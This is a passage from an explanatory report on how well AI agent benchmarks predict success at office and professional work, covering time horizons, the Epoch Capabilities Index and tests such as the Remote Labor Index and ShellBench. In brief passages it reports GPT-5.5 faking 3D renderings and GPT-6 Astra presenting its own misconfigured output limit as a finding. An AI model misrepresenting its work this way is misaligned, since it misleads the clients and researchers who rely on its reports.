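So a task's length was of little use for predicting an agent's success unless the kind of task was also known. Suppose an agent has a 100-minute horizon in software and a two-minute horizon when it operates a screen. With METR's typical slope, it would have a 50% chance of completing a 100-minute programming task and about a 3% chance with an equally long task on the screen.

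The estimate for screen work was rough. METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, so it assumed that agents' success rate fell with task length as it did for software. It took the human times from recordings of people demonstrating the tasks and lengthened them to allow for the tasks people failed. Agents were also improving at screen work about as fast as at software, though roughly two years behind. They have since completed most of OSWorld's short tasks, so the ratio of 40 to 100 describes early 2025.

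METR also found that some measures that seem similar to human task time, such as video length, are poor substitutes for it. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, the model's success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes. METR suspects that a longer video doesn't add many steps, since a question about an hour of film may depend on only a few moments. A person who can skip through the film also doesn't need an hour to answer the question.

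Price was no better a predictor on SWE-Lancer, the set of freelance programming jobs. The success rate of OpenAI's o1 had no significant relationship with what a job paid. This surprised METR, because the jobs seem to need much the same skills as its own software tasks.

How well human time predicts success can also depend on the model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, human time appeared to predict the failures of the older GPT-4 Turbo well but those of Gemini 2.5 Pro only weakly. As scores on a benchmark approach the maximum, the best models do nearly as well on its long questions as on its short ones. METR therefore treats a time horizon as meaningless for a benchmark if the slope relating success to human time is below 0.25 per doubling for more than half of the models.

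### Six thousand written tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from MIT, is the broadest test outside software of whether human time predicts AI success. It examines whether AI suddenly becomes able to do tasks of a certain length or improves gradually on short and long tasks together. A steep curve of success rate against task length would mean sudden changes, and a flat one would mean gradual improvement.

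The study began with 18,786 task descriptions from O\*NET. GPT-4 picked out 11,768 for which it estimated that a language model would save at least 10% of a worker's time. GPT-5 then turned these into specific assignments of about 150 words, each containing all the information needed. The July 2026 version of the study covers 6,648 of these tasks. For each assignment, five models from a pool of 41 each wrote an answer. The models in the pool dated from June 2023 to August 2025.

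Workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A score of 7 means a manager would accept the answer without changes as minimally sufficient, 8 means it is average quality for a worker in that job, and 9 means it is better than average. The workers also estimated how long the assignment would take a person. The researchers discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected, for reasons such as failed attention checks and implausible times.

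Of more than 60,000 ratings, 60.0% were at least 7, 49.7% were at least 8, and 27.0% were 9. A tenfold increase in human time lowered the log-odds of a rating of at least 7 by only 0.27. This effect is too consistent to be chance, but it is of little use for prediction. Knowing the human time improved the fit by about 0.005 on a scale from 0 (no improvement) to 1 (a perfect fit).

The table shows eight of the 22 job families. The slope is the change in log-odds for a tenfold longer task.

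| Job family | Success rate (score of 7 or more) | Average human time | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours | +0.06 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 64.9% | 3.8 hours | −0.06 |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours | −0.14 |
| Education and library | 61.0% | 7.5 hours | −0.15 |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours | −0.28 |
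| Business and financial operations | 55.6% | 13.7 hours | −0.18 |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours | −0.29 |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours | +0.07 |

The slopes for repair, healthcare and legal work are not statistically distinguishable from zero. The high success rate for repair work applies only to written tasks, because the study leaves out physical ones.

Models did better at office work than at computing, the reverse of the pattern in TheAgentCompany. This is partly because the computing assignments were longer. At the rate success fell with length across the whole study, the difference in average length would lower a success rate of 63.9% to about 59%, which accounts for roughly five of the eight points between the two kinds of work. Workers in different occupations may also have different standards. More importantly, the models in this study received everything they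 needed in the assignment and only had to write an answer, while the agents in TheAgentCompany had to find and open office files and question colleagues.

The success rates do little to show whether developers' attention or training data better explains the uneven results. Law has the lowest rate of all 22 families, which seems to favour attention, but computing, which gets the most attention, has a rate only slightly higher.

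### Why the slopes differ so much

METR's slope of 0.6 means that the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time the time a task takes a person doubles. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, so it lowers the log-odds by about 2.0. The table shows how this changes the success rate of an agent that starts at 60%.

| Relationship with human time | Fall in log-odds | New success rate |
|---|---|---|
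| Written tasks, Mertens and colleagues | 0.27 | 53% |
| METR's data, as refitted by Mertens and colleagues | 1.08 | 34% |
| METR's typical slope | 2.0 | 17% |
| Independent errors that the agent can't repair | 5.5 | 0.6% |

Mertens and colleagues obtained a flatter slope from METR's data than METR did, probably because they fitted one curve to models of very different strength. Pooling models this way could also flatten the curve for their own data, but when they fitted each of their 41 models separately, few of the curves were much steeper. Very short tasks don't explain the difference between the two datasets either, since the slope for METR's data changed only from 1.08 to 0.99 when they removed the shortest tasks.

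Errors in the human times probably explain a small part of the difference between the METR and MIT results. METR timed people at work, whereas the MIT participants estimated how long an assignment would take, nearly always after reading the AI answers. Random errors in those estimates put some short tasks among the long ones and some long tasks among the short ones, which makes length seem less important. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to turn a slope of 1.08 into one of 0.27, which they consider implausibly large. Starting from METR's steeper slope would require even larger errors.

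Task selection is a more likely cause. GPT-4 kept only tasks it classified as ones a language model could help with, and GPT-5 rejected assignments that needed outside information or anything other than text. Much of what makes a long job hard for an agent, such as finding the right file or keeping track of changes, was therefore missing from the assignments that remained.

The form of the answer may matter even more. One five-minute assignment is to prepare three restaurant bills with a happy-hour discount, two tax rates and a gift card. A model can do all of this in its answer, and a rater noticed when one model charged for a shared dish twice. Another assignment, which a worker estimated would take a week, is to design a nine-month training programme for future managers at a manufacturer with 1,200 employees. A person would presumably spend much of that week talking to managers and working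 out details, but the model had to describe the programme in no more than 700 words, and the rater judged only the description. If short tasks need complete work while long ones need only a good outline, the success rate will fall slowly as tasks get longer.

Mertens and colleagues argue that the word limit would, if anything, have made long tasks harder and the curve steeper. They also point out that 84% of the answers were shorter than 600 words, so most models did not seem to need more room. The models may have had enough room for the answers they tried to write, but that doesn't show that a 600-word answer is equivalent to a week's work.

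A stricter standard made the curve slightly flatter. The slope was 0.26 when the researchers counted only scores of at least 8, and 0.21 when they counted only scores of 9. Lenient grading alone is therefore not a good explanation for the flatness. The difference between judging a whole answer and checking every part of it may matter more. A reader can accept a good plan with a small mistake, but one mistake can make a program fail its tests. Disagreement among raters would also flatten the curve, because random ratings pull both high and low success rates towards the middle.

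Researchers could separate these causes by giving the same agents a set of long office jobs in two forms, one requiring a written plan and the other requiring the finished files, and timing people on both. If the curve were steep only for the finished files, the form of the answer would be the main reason.

The slope is also so flat, at only 0.08 per doubling (a third of METR's minimum), that time horizons for written work are almost meaningless. The MIT curve gives a 50% horizon of about 100 hours, nearly four times METR's highest figure for November 2026, even though the curve includes weak models from 2023. That figure doesn't mean those models could do two and a half weeks of office work.

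Doubling times have the same problem. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the length of task the best models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, compared with METR's 3.6 months. The log-odds of success rose by only 0.41 a year, but the doubling time is short because doubling a task's length lowers them by just 0.09 for these models. If each doubling lowered them by 0.6, as in METR's data, the same improvement would give a doubling time of about a year and a half. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate, which rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025 for tasks of about an hour and a half.

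### Counting steps instead of minutes

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, who surveyed the 43 agent benchmarks, measure a task's complexity by the number of steps in its workflow. This avoids a weakness of human time, which includes work that doesn't give an agent more chances to fail. For example, waiting for a slow program to finish adds time but no decisions. Counting steps also fits METR's suggestion about videos, where a longer video adds hardly any steps.

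Mertens and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the different slopes. In their model, a task contains a chain of actions, each of which must succeed before the next can begin. The success rate falls steeply if this chain grows quickly as tasks get longer, and slowly if longer tasks mostly contain more independent parts. This would mean that long engineering tasks (with a slope of −0.34) involve longer chains than long healthcare tasks (−0.06). The researchers did not count the actions, so this is only an interpretation of the slopes.

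The number of steps in a task depends on what counts as a step. Entering 300 receipts could be one step, 300 steps or several thousand clicks. An agent that writes a program to read the receipts might need only a few commands where a clerk needs hundreds of actions. Grouping actions by purpose makes people and agents easier to compare, but then "enter the receipts" is a single step whether there are three or 300. Steps also differ in difficulty. GPT-5 failed some of METR's tasks on every attempt, and one step it couldn't do would be enough to cause that, even in a short task.

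Nguyen and Fithian's difficulty estimates avoid these problems because they are based on AI results, and so reflect whatever made a task hard for the systems that tried it. The estimates are useful for comparing models, but they can't replace human time or a count of steps for an employer with an untested task, because making an estimate requires running several AI systems on the task first.

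## Do scores on software carry over to other work?

Employers usually have no AI results for a task that benchmarks don't cover, but they can easily look up models' coding scores. Those scores would be a fair guide, and the excess of software in benchmarks would do little harm, if models that are good at software were also good at everything else. There are good reasons to think skill at software may carry over. Models that lead on one benchmark tend to lead on others. An agent that can program can also use code to edit spreadsheets, convert documents and analyse data, as the agents did in Wang and colleagues' comparison with human professionals.

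### How the Epoch Capabilities Index merges benchmarks

The research organisation Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The approach, developed in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), resembles item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

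expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, or ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and the slope α controls how quickly scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three from the scores alone, so D measures how hard a benchmark is for AI systems, not for people. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

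The slope matters because equally difficult benchmarks can separate the same models by different amounts. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. Going from a model with an ECI of 140 to one with an ECI of 150 should raise the score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

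Under this formula, a model with a higher ECI has a higher expected score on every benchmark. If this were often false for real models, a single number per model would predict their scores badly. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the predictions from an index of 39 benchmarks match the actual scores very well.

### How much one factor explains

Epoch AI compared how 15 benchmarks rank the models they have in common. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If the scores were normally distributed, two benchmarks from the same category would rank two models in the same order about 80% of the time. For benchmarks from different categories,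 the figure would be about 75%, compared with 50% by chance.

Another method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. In Epoch AI's data, this sum accounts for about half of the variation, and every benchmark Epoch AI lists for it has a positive weight. Studies of fewer benchmarks find a larger share. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten standard benchmarks.

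Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and practically every benchmark would rank those two the same way. Buyers normally choose between models released within a few months of each other, and benchmarks probably agree less about those.

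*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compared models from two periods on four older benchmarks. The general factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards, when models trained for long reasoning appeared. This is only weak evidence that models are becoming more specialised, because the comparison uses eight models from the earlier period and four from the later one.

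The categories are a bigger problem for anyone interested in office work. Epoch AI sorted its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so the 0.68 figure mostly doesn't compare coding with clerical tasks. Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Messier*, say the data behind the ECI focus mainly on coding and mathematics. They built their own capability scores from 30 agent benchmarks, seven of which test professional office work, and their ranking of models had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the ECI. This is somewhat reassuring, but the two collections share several benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld.

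After removing the general factor, Epoch AI found a smaller pattern in the remaining variation. TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work, had the largest weight in this pattern, followed by OSUniverse, which tests computer use. Tests of visual understanding and very hard mathematics had negative weights. Epoch AI named the pattern "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The pattern is only borderline significant, and Epoch AI had to estimate missing scores from those of similar models. Still, TheAgentCompany is also absent from the 12 benchmarks that make up most of the weight in the general factor, so a model's general score may predict its performance on simulated office work less well than on most other tests.

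Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. Under the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability governs seemingly unrelated tasks, so anything that raises it helps with all of them. Under the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate, and models improve at all of them because developers pay for training in each. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. But if the contingent explanation is right, models would lag on chores that no developer has trained them for, and correlations between well-known benchmarks could not reveal that lag. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

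### The order of models and the level of success

People who say that software scores carry over may mean that the better model on software will also be better at office work, or that a model that completes 70% of software tasks will complete about 70% of office tasks. The general factor supports only the first claim.

The ECI formula shows why. In an invented example, a software test has a difficulty of 145, an office test has a difficulty of 165, and both have a slope of 0.1.

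| Model's ECI | Software test | Office test |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 62% | 18% |
| 155 | 73% | 27% |

In this example, the general factor explains all the differences between the models, and they rank in the same order on both tests. But to predict the 18% from the 62%, you would still need to know how hard the office test is, and finding that out requires running models on it.

Xu and colleagues published success rates for each kind of work in TheAgentCompany, the simulated software firm, so we can recalculate the overall score with different task mixes.

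| Task mix | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own 175 tasks | 30.3% | 26.3% |
| All seven categories count equally | 22.8% | 20.1% |
| Administration and finance only | 11.1% | 7.4% |

Software makes up 39% of the benchmark's own mix but 14% when the categories are weighted equally. The models rank in the same order in all three rows, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's score falls by almost two thirds and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's falls by a larger fraction.

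The last row covers only 27 tasks, of which Gemini 2.5 Pro completed three and Claude 3.7 Sonnet two. A one-task lead is weak evidence that the models' order holds, and in project management the order was reversed, also by one task. The drop in scores from software to other work is better supported.

Scores can differ even between benchmarks with nearly the same name. AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, tests business workflows. OpenAI reports scores of 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, reports 69% and 60% on its own implementation. GPT-6 Astra scores higher in both, but the two sources give very different estimates of how often GPT-5.6 Sol completes a business workflow.

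Krsteski and colleagues found that the best agents' scores rose fastest in programming, while professional office work remained the hardest. Scoring rules may explain some of that difference. Three of the seven office benchmarks can require an agent to pass every one of several checks to get any credit, and one of them, a legal benchmark, averages 60 checks per task. But SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, is also all-or-nothing, so scoring probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

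A high rank on the ECI doesn't guarantee acceptable work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two models that lead the ECI.

### Models that lead on one kind of work and trail on another

Epoch AI also calculates versions of the index for software (SWE-ECI) and mathematics (Math-ECI). For each, it keeps the benchmarks' difficulty and slope values but re-estimates a model's capability using only that field's tests. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scores higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on the general ECI (166 to 164) but lower on SWE-ECI (164 to 167). According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude models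 have done better on software than their general scores predict.

These versions compare models with each other, but they can't show whether AI is better at software than at mathematics. As Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains, the method puts every field on the same scale as the general index, so software and mathematics appear to improve at the same overall pace even if their real rates differ.

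A new model can score higher than its predecessor on coding but lower on office work. GPT-6 Astra scored 62 on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, seven points more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But on Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, it scored about 45 Elo points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol, which corresponds to winning about 44% of direct comparisons between the two. GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may have stopped working too early.

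The other office tests don't show a general decline. GPT-6 Astra gained about 90 Elo points on AA-Briefcase, a test of multi-week projects with thousands of source files. Its ratings for analysis rose but its ratings for presentation fell, a split that its improved coding scores would not have revealed.

A model can also lead on broad professional work but be weak at software. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 11 technical and professional fields but calls it bad at software engineering.

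Results from different coding tests aren't always consistent either. The scores below are from OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with other models. DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench are both coding benchmarks, and in Terminal-Bench the agent works through typed commands.

| Model | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | 57.9% | 41.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 52.6% | 26.9% |
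| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.7% | 37.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.9% | 44.5% | 17.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4% | 55.8% | 31.4% |

These models rank in almost the same order on Terminal-Bench and AutomationBench, with a rank correlation of 0.9. The correlation is only 0.4 between DeepSWE and AutomationBench, and 0.3 between the two coding tests, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench. Five models are too few for a reliable estimate, and all five are within seven points of each other on DeepSWE, so small errors could change their order. But anyone who chose GPT-5.6 Sol over Claude Fable 5.1 because of its DeepSWE score would have got the weaker model for business workflows. Gemini 3.8 Flash is a more extreme case. It has no AutomationBench score, but it scored 73.8% on DeepSWE, nearly matching GPT-6 Astra, and only 19.1% on Terminal-Bench.

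### Does training on code help with office work?

Correlations between finished models' scores on software and other work can't establish whether skills transfer, because developers train each model on many kinds of work. An experiment by Ritchie and colleagues at Surge AI gives better evidence that they do, because training a model only on office tasks raised its software score. Training on software may not improve office work as much, though. It might teach a model to check its work, but it would give the model little experience of questioning a reluctant colleague or deciding which of two expense policies is current.

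The Claudiness pattern is consistent with some transfer from code, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models also did unusually well on TheAgentCompany and OSWorld. But those scores could have other causes. Anthropic may also have trained its models to operate computers, and many of TheAgentCompany's tasks are software tasks.

Researchers could settle much of this by training one copy of a model on graded software tasks and another on the same number of graded office tasks, then testing both on new office work. If the copy trained on software improved nearly as much as the other, the shortage of realistic office tasks would matter less for training, though an employer would still need office tests to know how well the model does that work.

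### Choosing a model and predicting its success

A software-heavy benchmark is adequate for choosing between models when one is far ahead on several coding tests. A buyer comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130 on the ECI, with GPT-5, at 150, could reasonably expect GPT-5 to be better at most office work too. When models are only two or three points apart, like GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, their order can change between kinds of work, and even between coding tests, so the buyer needs results from the kind of work the model will do.

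A software-heavy benchmark is a misleading guide to how often an agent will succeed at other work, even if the agent leads the benchmark by a wide margin. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score on TheAgentCompany was 2.7 times its success rate in administration and finance. An employer can't correct for this by lowering every score by the same proportion, because software scores can also underestimate success at other work. In Mertens and colleagues' study of written assignments, models did better at office work than at computing.

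## Does the gap persist on the tests of late 2026?

In 2025 the best agent completed only 3 of TheAgentCompany's 27 administration and finance tasks. Developers have since replaced those models more than once, and researchers have built harder tests of work outside software. On some of these tests, the best agents now succeed more than half the time. But few of them compare this work directly with software work, so they are better evidence of how good agents have become at it than of whether agents are still worse at it than at software.

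### Paid freelance projects

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index (RLI) for Epoch AI. The RLI consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients on Upwork, an online marketplace. Each project comes with the client's brief, any input files and the work the freelancer delivered. Freelancers reported spending an average of 29 hours on a project, and clients paid an average of $600. One 60-hour project was to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds from photographs, and five animations of its features. Another project, a new arrangement of the song "Singing in the Rain", took 30 hours.

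The index includes only projects whose results people can judge by eye or ear. It therefore contains a lot of design, video and audio work and is a poor guide to how well agents do office chores. In the original study, three people compared the agent's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would find the agent's work at least as good. The score is the share of projects that pass.

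The table combines figures from Brand and Burnham, Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, and 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). The last is a Chinese news report on an update by the Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with Scale AI. The project counts are calculated from the percentages, assuming that Claude Fable 5.2 attempted all 240 projects.

| Date | Best system | Projects passed | Score |
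|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 6 of 240 | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 of 240 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 35 of 218 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 99 of 240 | 41.3% |

US export controls interrupted the July run before Claude Fable 5 had attempted the last 22 projects. If it had failed all 22, its score would still have been the highest of that round, at 14.6%.

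Better working conditions may explain part of the rise. In the first round, the index's developers gave models one hour per project and little of the software that such work requires. They ran the models in two scaffolds of their own, while Manus, the commercial agent that scored highest, has its own scaffold. The developers later allowed much more time and installed more programs, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4%, so the one-hour limit was not the main obstacle for the models of that period.

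The July set-up was more elaborate, giving agents 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor and tools for operating a computer. One agent did the work, and another opened the files, checked them against the brief as a demanding client would, and sent back anything faulty until the work passed or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety credits this loop with turning extra spending into better work. All three new models in that round beat every earlier one. But the models and the scaffold changed together, so separating their effects would require running an older model in the new scaffold.

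Scores from the same round are a better guide to differences between models. In July, Claude Fable 5 scored 16.1%, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Fable 5 could spend $150 per project and the others $50, but its tokens also cost more, so its budget bought less than three times as many. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. If Anthropic tested all three under the same conditions, the 20-point lead comes from the model. Better models are therefore probably the main cause of the rise since July. It is unclear how much of the earlier rise, from 2.5% to 16.1%, came from better models.

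In one of the failed projects, a 3D modelling job, GPT-5.5 faked the renderings, the finished-looking pictures that 3D software produces from a model. A judge could detect this only by opening the 3D model and examining its shape. The invented bill figures of 2025 were a similar failure.

Such cases are hard for AI judges too. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing human judges with an automatic one, it overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold and Claude Opus 4.8 about 2.5 times, although it ranked the models in roughly the right order. Judging a project fairly requires opening the files in the right professional program and using them as a client would, and agents are particularly weak at this. 新智元 also reports that the time a task takes people, which predicts agents' failures in programming, did not predict them on the RLI.

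### Tasks written by professionals

OpenAI built GDPval to cover a wider range of work. It selected 44 largely digital occupations from the nine industries that contribute most to US output, and professionals wrote 30 tasks for each occupation. The tasks take a person seven hours on average. Experts compare the agent's work with a professional's and choose the better one or call a tie. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%, for a combined score of 74%.

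*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes GDPval as close to saturation. Artificial Analysis has tested newer models on its own version of GDPval, but it compares models only with each other, so the results can't show how often a model matches a professional.

GDPval's tasks are tidier than most office work. In one, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to write a report on an insurance claim, using two field investigators' reports and some images supplied with the task. A real supervisor might first have to find the reports or ask an investigator about a gap in them. About 5% of the tasks have also become easier with time, because they are set at a date that has now passed and a later model can look up what happened. One of these asks for an analysis of the energy market for the first half of 2025.

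APEX-Agents includes some of the messiness that other tests leave out. By February 2026 it had 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, each of which takes an expert about two hours. In one, the agent has to decide whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law. The agent's folder also contains files about another client and about privacy laws from outside Europe. An AI judge checks the answer against a list of facts. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in February, 30%.

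That score may be too low as a measure of ability. The professionals who wrote the tasks used language models to help make them harder, so the tasks may be less typical of the three professions than they appear. The scaffold also has 79 tools, many of which duplicate what a few lines of Python can do, and the agent has to choose which to keep available. Brand and Burnham suspect the models would do better in a simpler coding scaffold.

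For Agents' Last Exam, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley collected 1,490 assignments from more than 250 professionals in 55 industries. The assignments take a person hours to weeks, and include preparing a legal filing and designing a part for manufacture. An agent passes only if the work it delivers is complete and correct. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026), the best system, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, passed 26.2%.

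The hardest assignments require an agent to keep track of many steps and get every part right. GPT-5.5 completed 8.6% of them, and Claude Opus 4.7, in Anthropic's Claude Code, completed none. Spending more didn't reliably help, since one setup that used $630 of computing power succeeded only 2.9% of the time.

These results are from July or earlier, and current models would probably do better. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the RLI in July, less than a third of the score Anthropic reported for GPT-6 Astra four months later.

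### Whole simulated workdays

ORGWorld comes closer to testing the routine running of an office, which none of the tests above covers. Each of its 56 simulated workdays combines ordinary duties with a project that spans several departments, and only the agent's simulated colleagues can complete the parts of that project. The agent has to get them to do so while keeping up with its own duties as new events arrive. It fails the whole day if it misses one responsibility or takes one forbidden action.

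Wong tested 18 models. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 39 of the 56 days (69.6%) and Gemini 4 Carbon completed 31 (55.4%), but 13 models completed less than 20%. The 95% interval for Claude Fable 5.2 is about 57% to 80%, so even its lower end is far above most of the other models' scores.

The grading rule exaggerates differences in how much of the work models do correctly. Suppose each day has ten responsibilities and the agent's chance of meeting one doesn't depend on whether it meets the others. An agent that meets 96.5% of its responsibilities would complete 70% of the days, while one that meets 85% would complete 20%.

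On the same assumption of independence, an agent that completes 69.6% of days would get through a five-day week without a failed day only about 16% of the time. Completing 69.6% of days is still a large change from 2025, when the best agent completed fewer than a third of TheAgentCompany's shorter tasks.

### Everyday requests

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on personal errands instead of professional work. The researchers started from more than 10 million requests that people had sent to AI assistants, grouped similar ones by computer, and based 100 new tasks on 233 of the groups. The request in a typical task is only 43 words long, but the agent also gets a folder with a median of 188 files, such as emails, receipts, calendars and chat logs. Some files are out of date, contradict each other or contain phishing messages.

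Ten tasks have automatic tests. For the other 90, an AI judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, checks a list of criteria, and an agent must meet all of them to pass. More than half of the criteria concern safety, such as not revealing private information in a reply. Koc and colleagues ran 12 models in up to five scaffolds each. Averaged over the scaffolds, GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol 61.4%. The weakest model, GPT-6 Luna, passed 18.8%.

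In one task the agent has to choose a restaurant that everyone at a dinner party can reach, afford and eat at. One restaurant is open according to a saved listing, but according to an email, a private party has booked it for the evening. Another restaurant has two branches, and the available table is at the more distant one. Agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, yet only 152 attempts passed. Agents were also asked to name the files that supported their conclusions about budget and timing, and failing to do so was the only fault in 331 of the failures.

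Without that requirement, 483 of the 531 attempts (91%) would have passed instead of 29%. So the agents could usually plan the dinner, but they often failed to finish the note in the form the user wanted. How often this happened depended on the scaffold. With GPT-6.1 Sol, eight of nine attempts in Codex failed only for this reason, compared with one of nine in OpenClaw. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 51% of all failures were omissions of this general kind, where an agent found the right information but left part of the job undone.

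Other failures were more serious. In a task about reconciling freight bills, 214 of 531 attempts (40%) recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. In another, 422 attempts (79%) gave no adequate plan for who would collect a child from school. An answer that never mentioned the child also failed, so agents may often have overlooked the problem, which a parent would be unlikely to do.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) argues that Claude Fable 5.2 still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks, but no longer because of simple errors. The freight payments look like simple errors, but the ShellBench figures combine 12 models, some much weaker than Claude Fable 5.2.

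Koc (2026) reports in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* that GPT-6 Astra, the best model, passed 75.1% of tasks at least once in three attempts and 48.8% all three times. If every attempt at every task had an independent 62.5% chance of success, the figures would be about 95% and 24%. The model therefore does about half of the tasks reliably, fails about a quarter every time and is inconsistent on the rest. GPT-5 had a similar pattern on METR's software tasks.

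Some of the inconsistency comes from the judge. When Koc and colleagues had it grade 40 unchanged answers several times, six of them received both a pass and a fail. They also had people check its verdicts on individual criteria, and the people disagreed with 16 of its 80 fails and 12 of its 198 passes. One wrong fail on a criterion is enough to make a good answer fail overall, while a wrong pass can let a bad answer succeed, so the true success rates could be higher or lower than the published ones.

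### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI's researchers tested six models as agents on 11 realistic tasks from the researchers' own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best. On average, these two models' work met 65% of the rubric Epoch AI would apply to an employee.

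Hong and colleagues write that a manager would have rejected or revised every result if a person had submitted it, so a score of 65% does not mean that Epoch AI could hand over 65% of the work. The requirements that agents met may also have been the easier ones. For example, the agents could suggest promising research directions but had more trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

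When GPT-6 Astra ran a small pilot experiment on other AI models, it set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A researcher who saw that many blank answers would normally check the settings first.

On a design task, Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style but still produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while Epoch AI's designer made a clean and simple one.

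The choice of tasks makes the agents look somewhat worse than they would across all of Epoch AI's work. The researchers removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If researchers drop each task once agents can do it, agents will always seem to fail at the job. The newer models that Hong tested in November also fell short.

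### Why the scores can't be ranked

The table gives the best result on each test. The time for ORGWorld is the length of the simulated day, not a measurement of people at work.

| Test | Task source | Human time | Grading | Best score | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Paid freelance projects | 29 hours | People, against a freelancer's work | 41.3%, Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 |
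| GDPval | Professionals in 44 occupations | 7 hours | Experts, against a professional's work | 74%, GPT-5.2 Pro | February 2026 |
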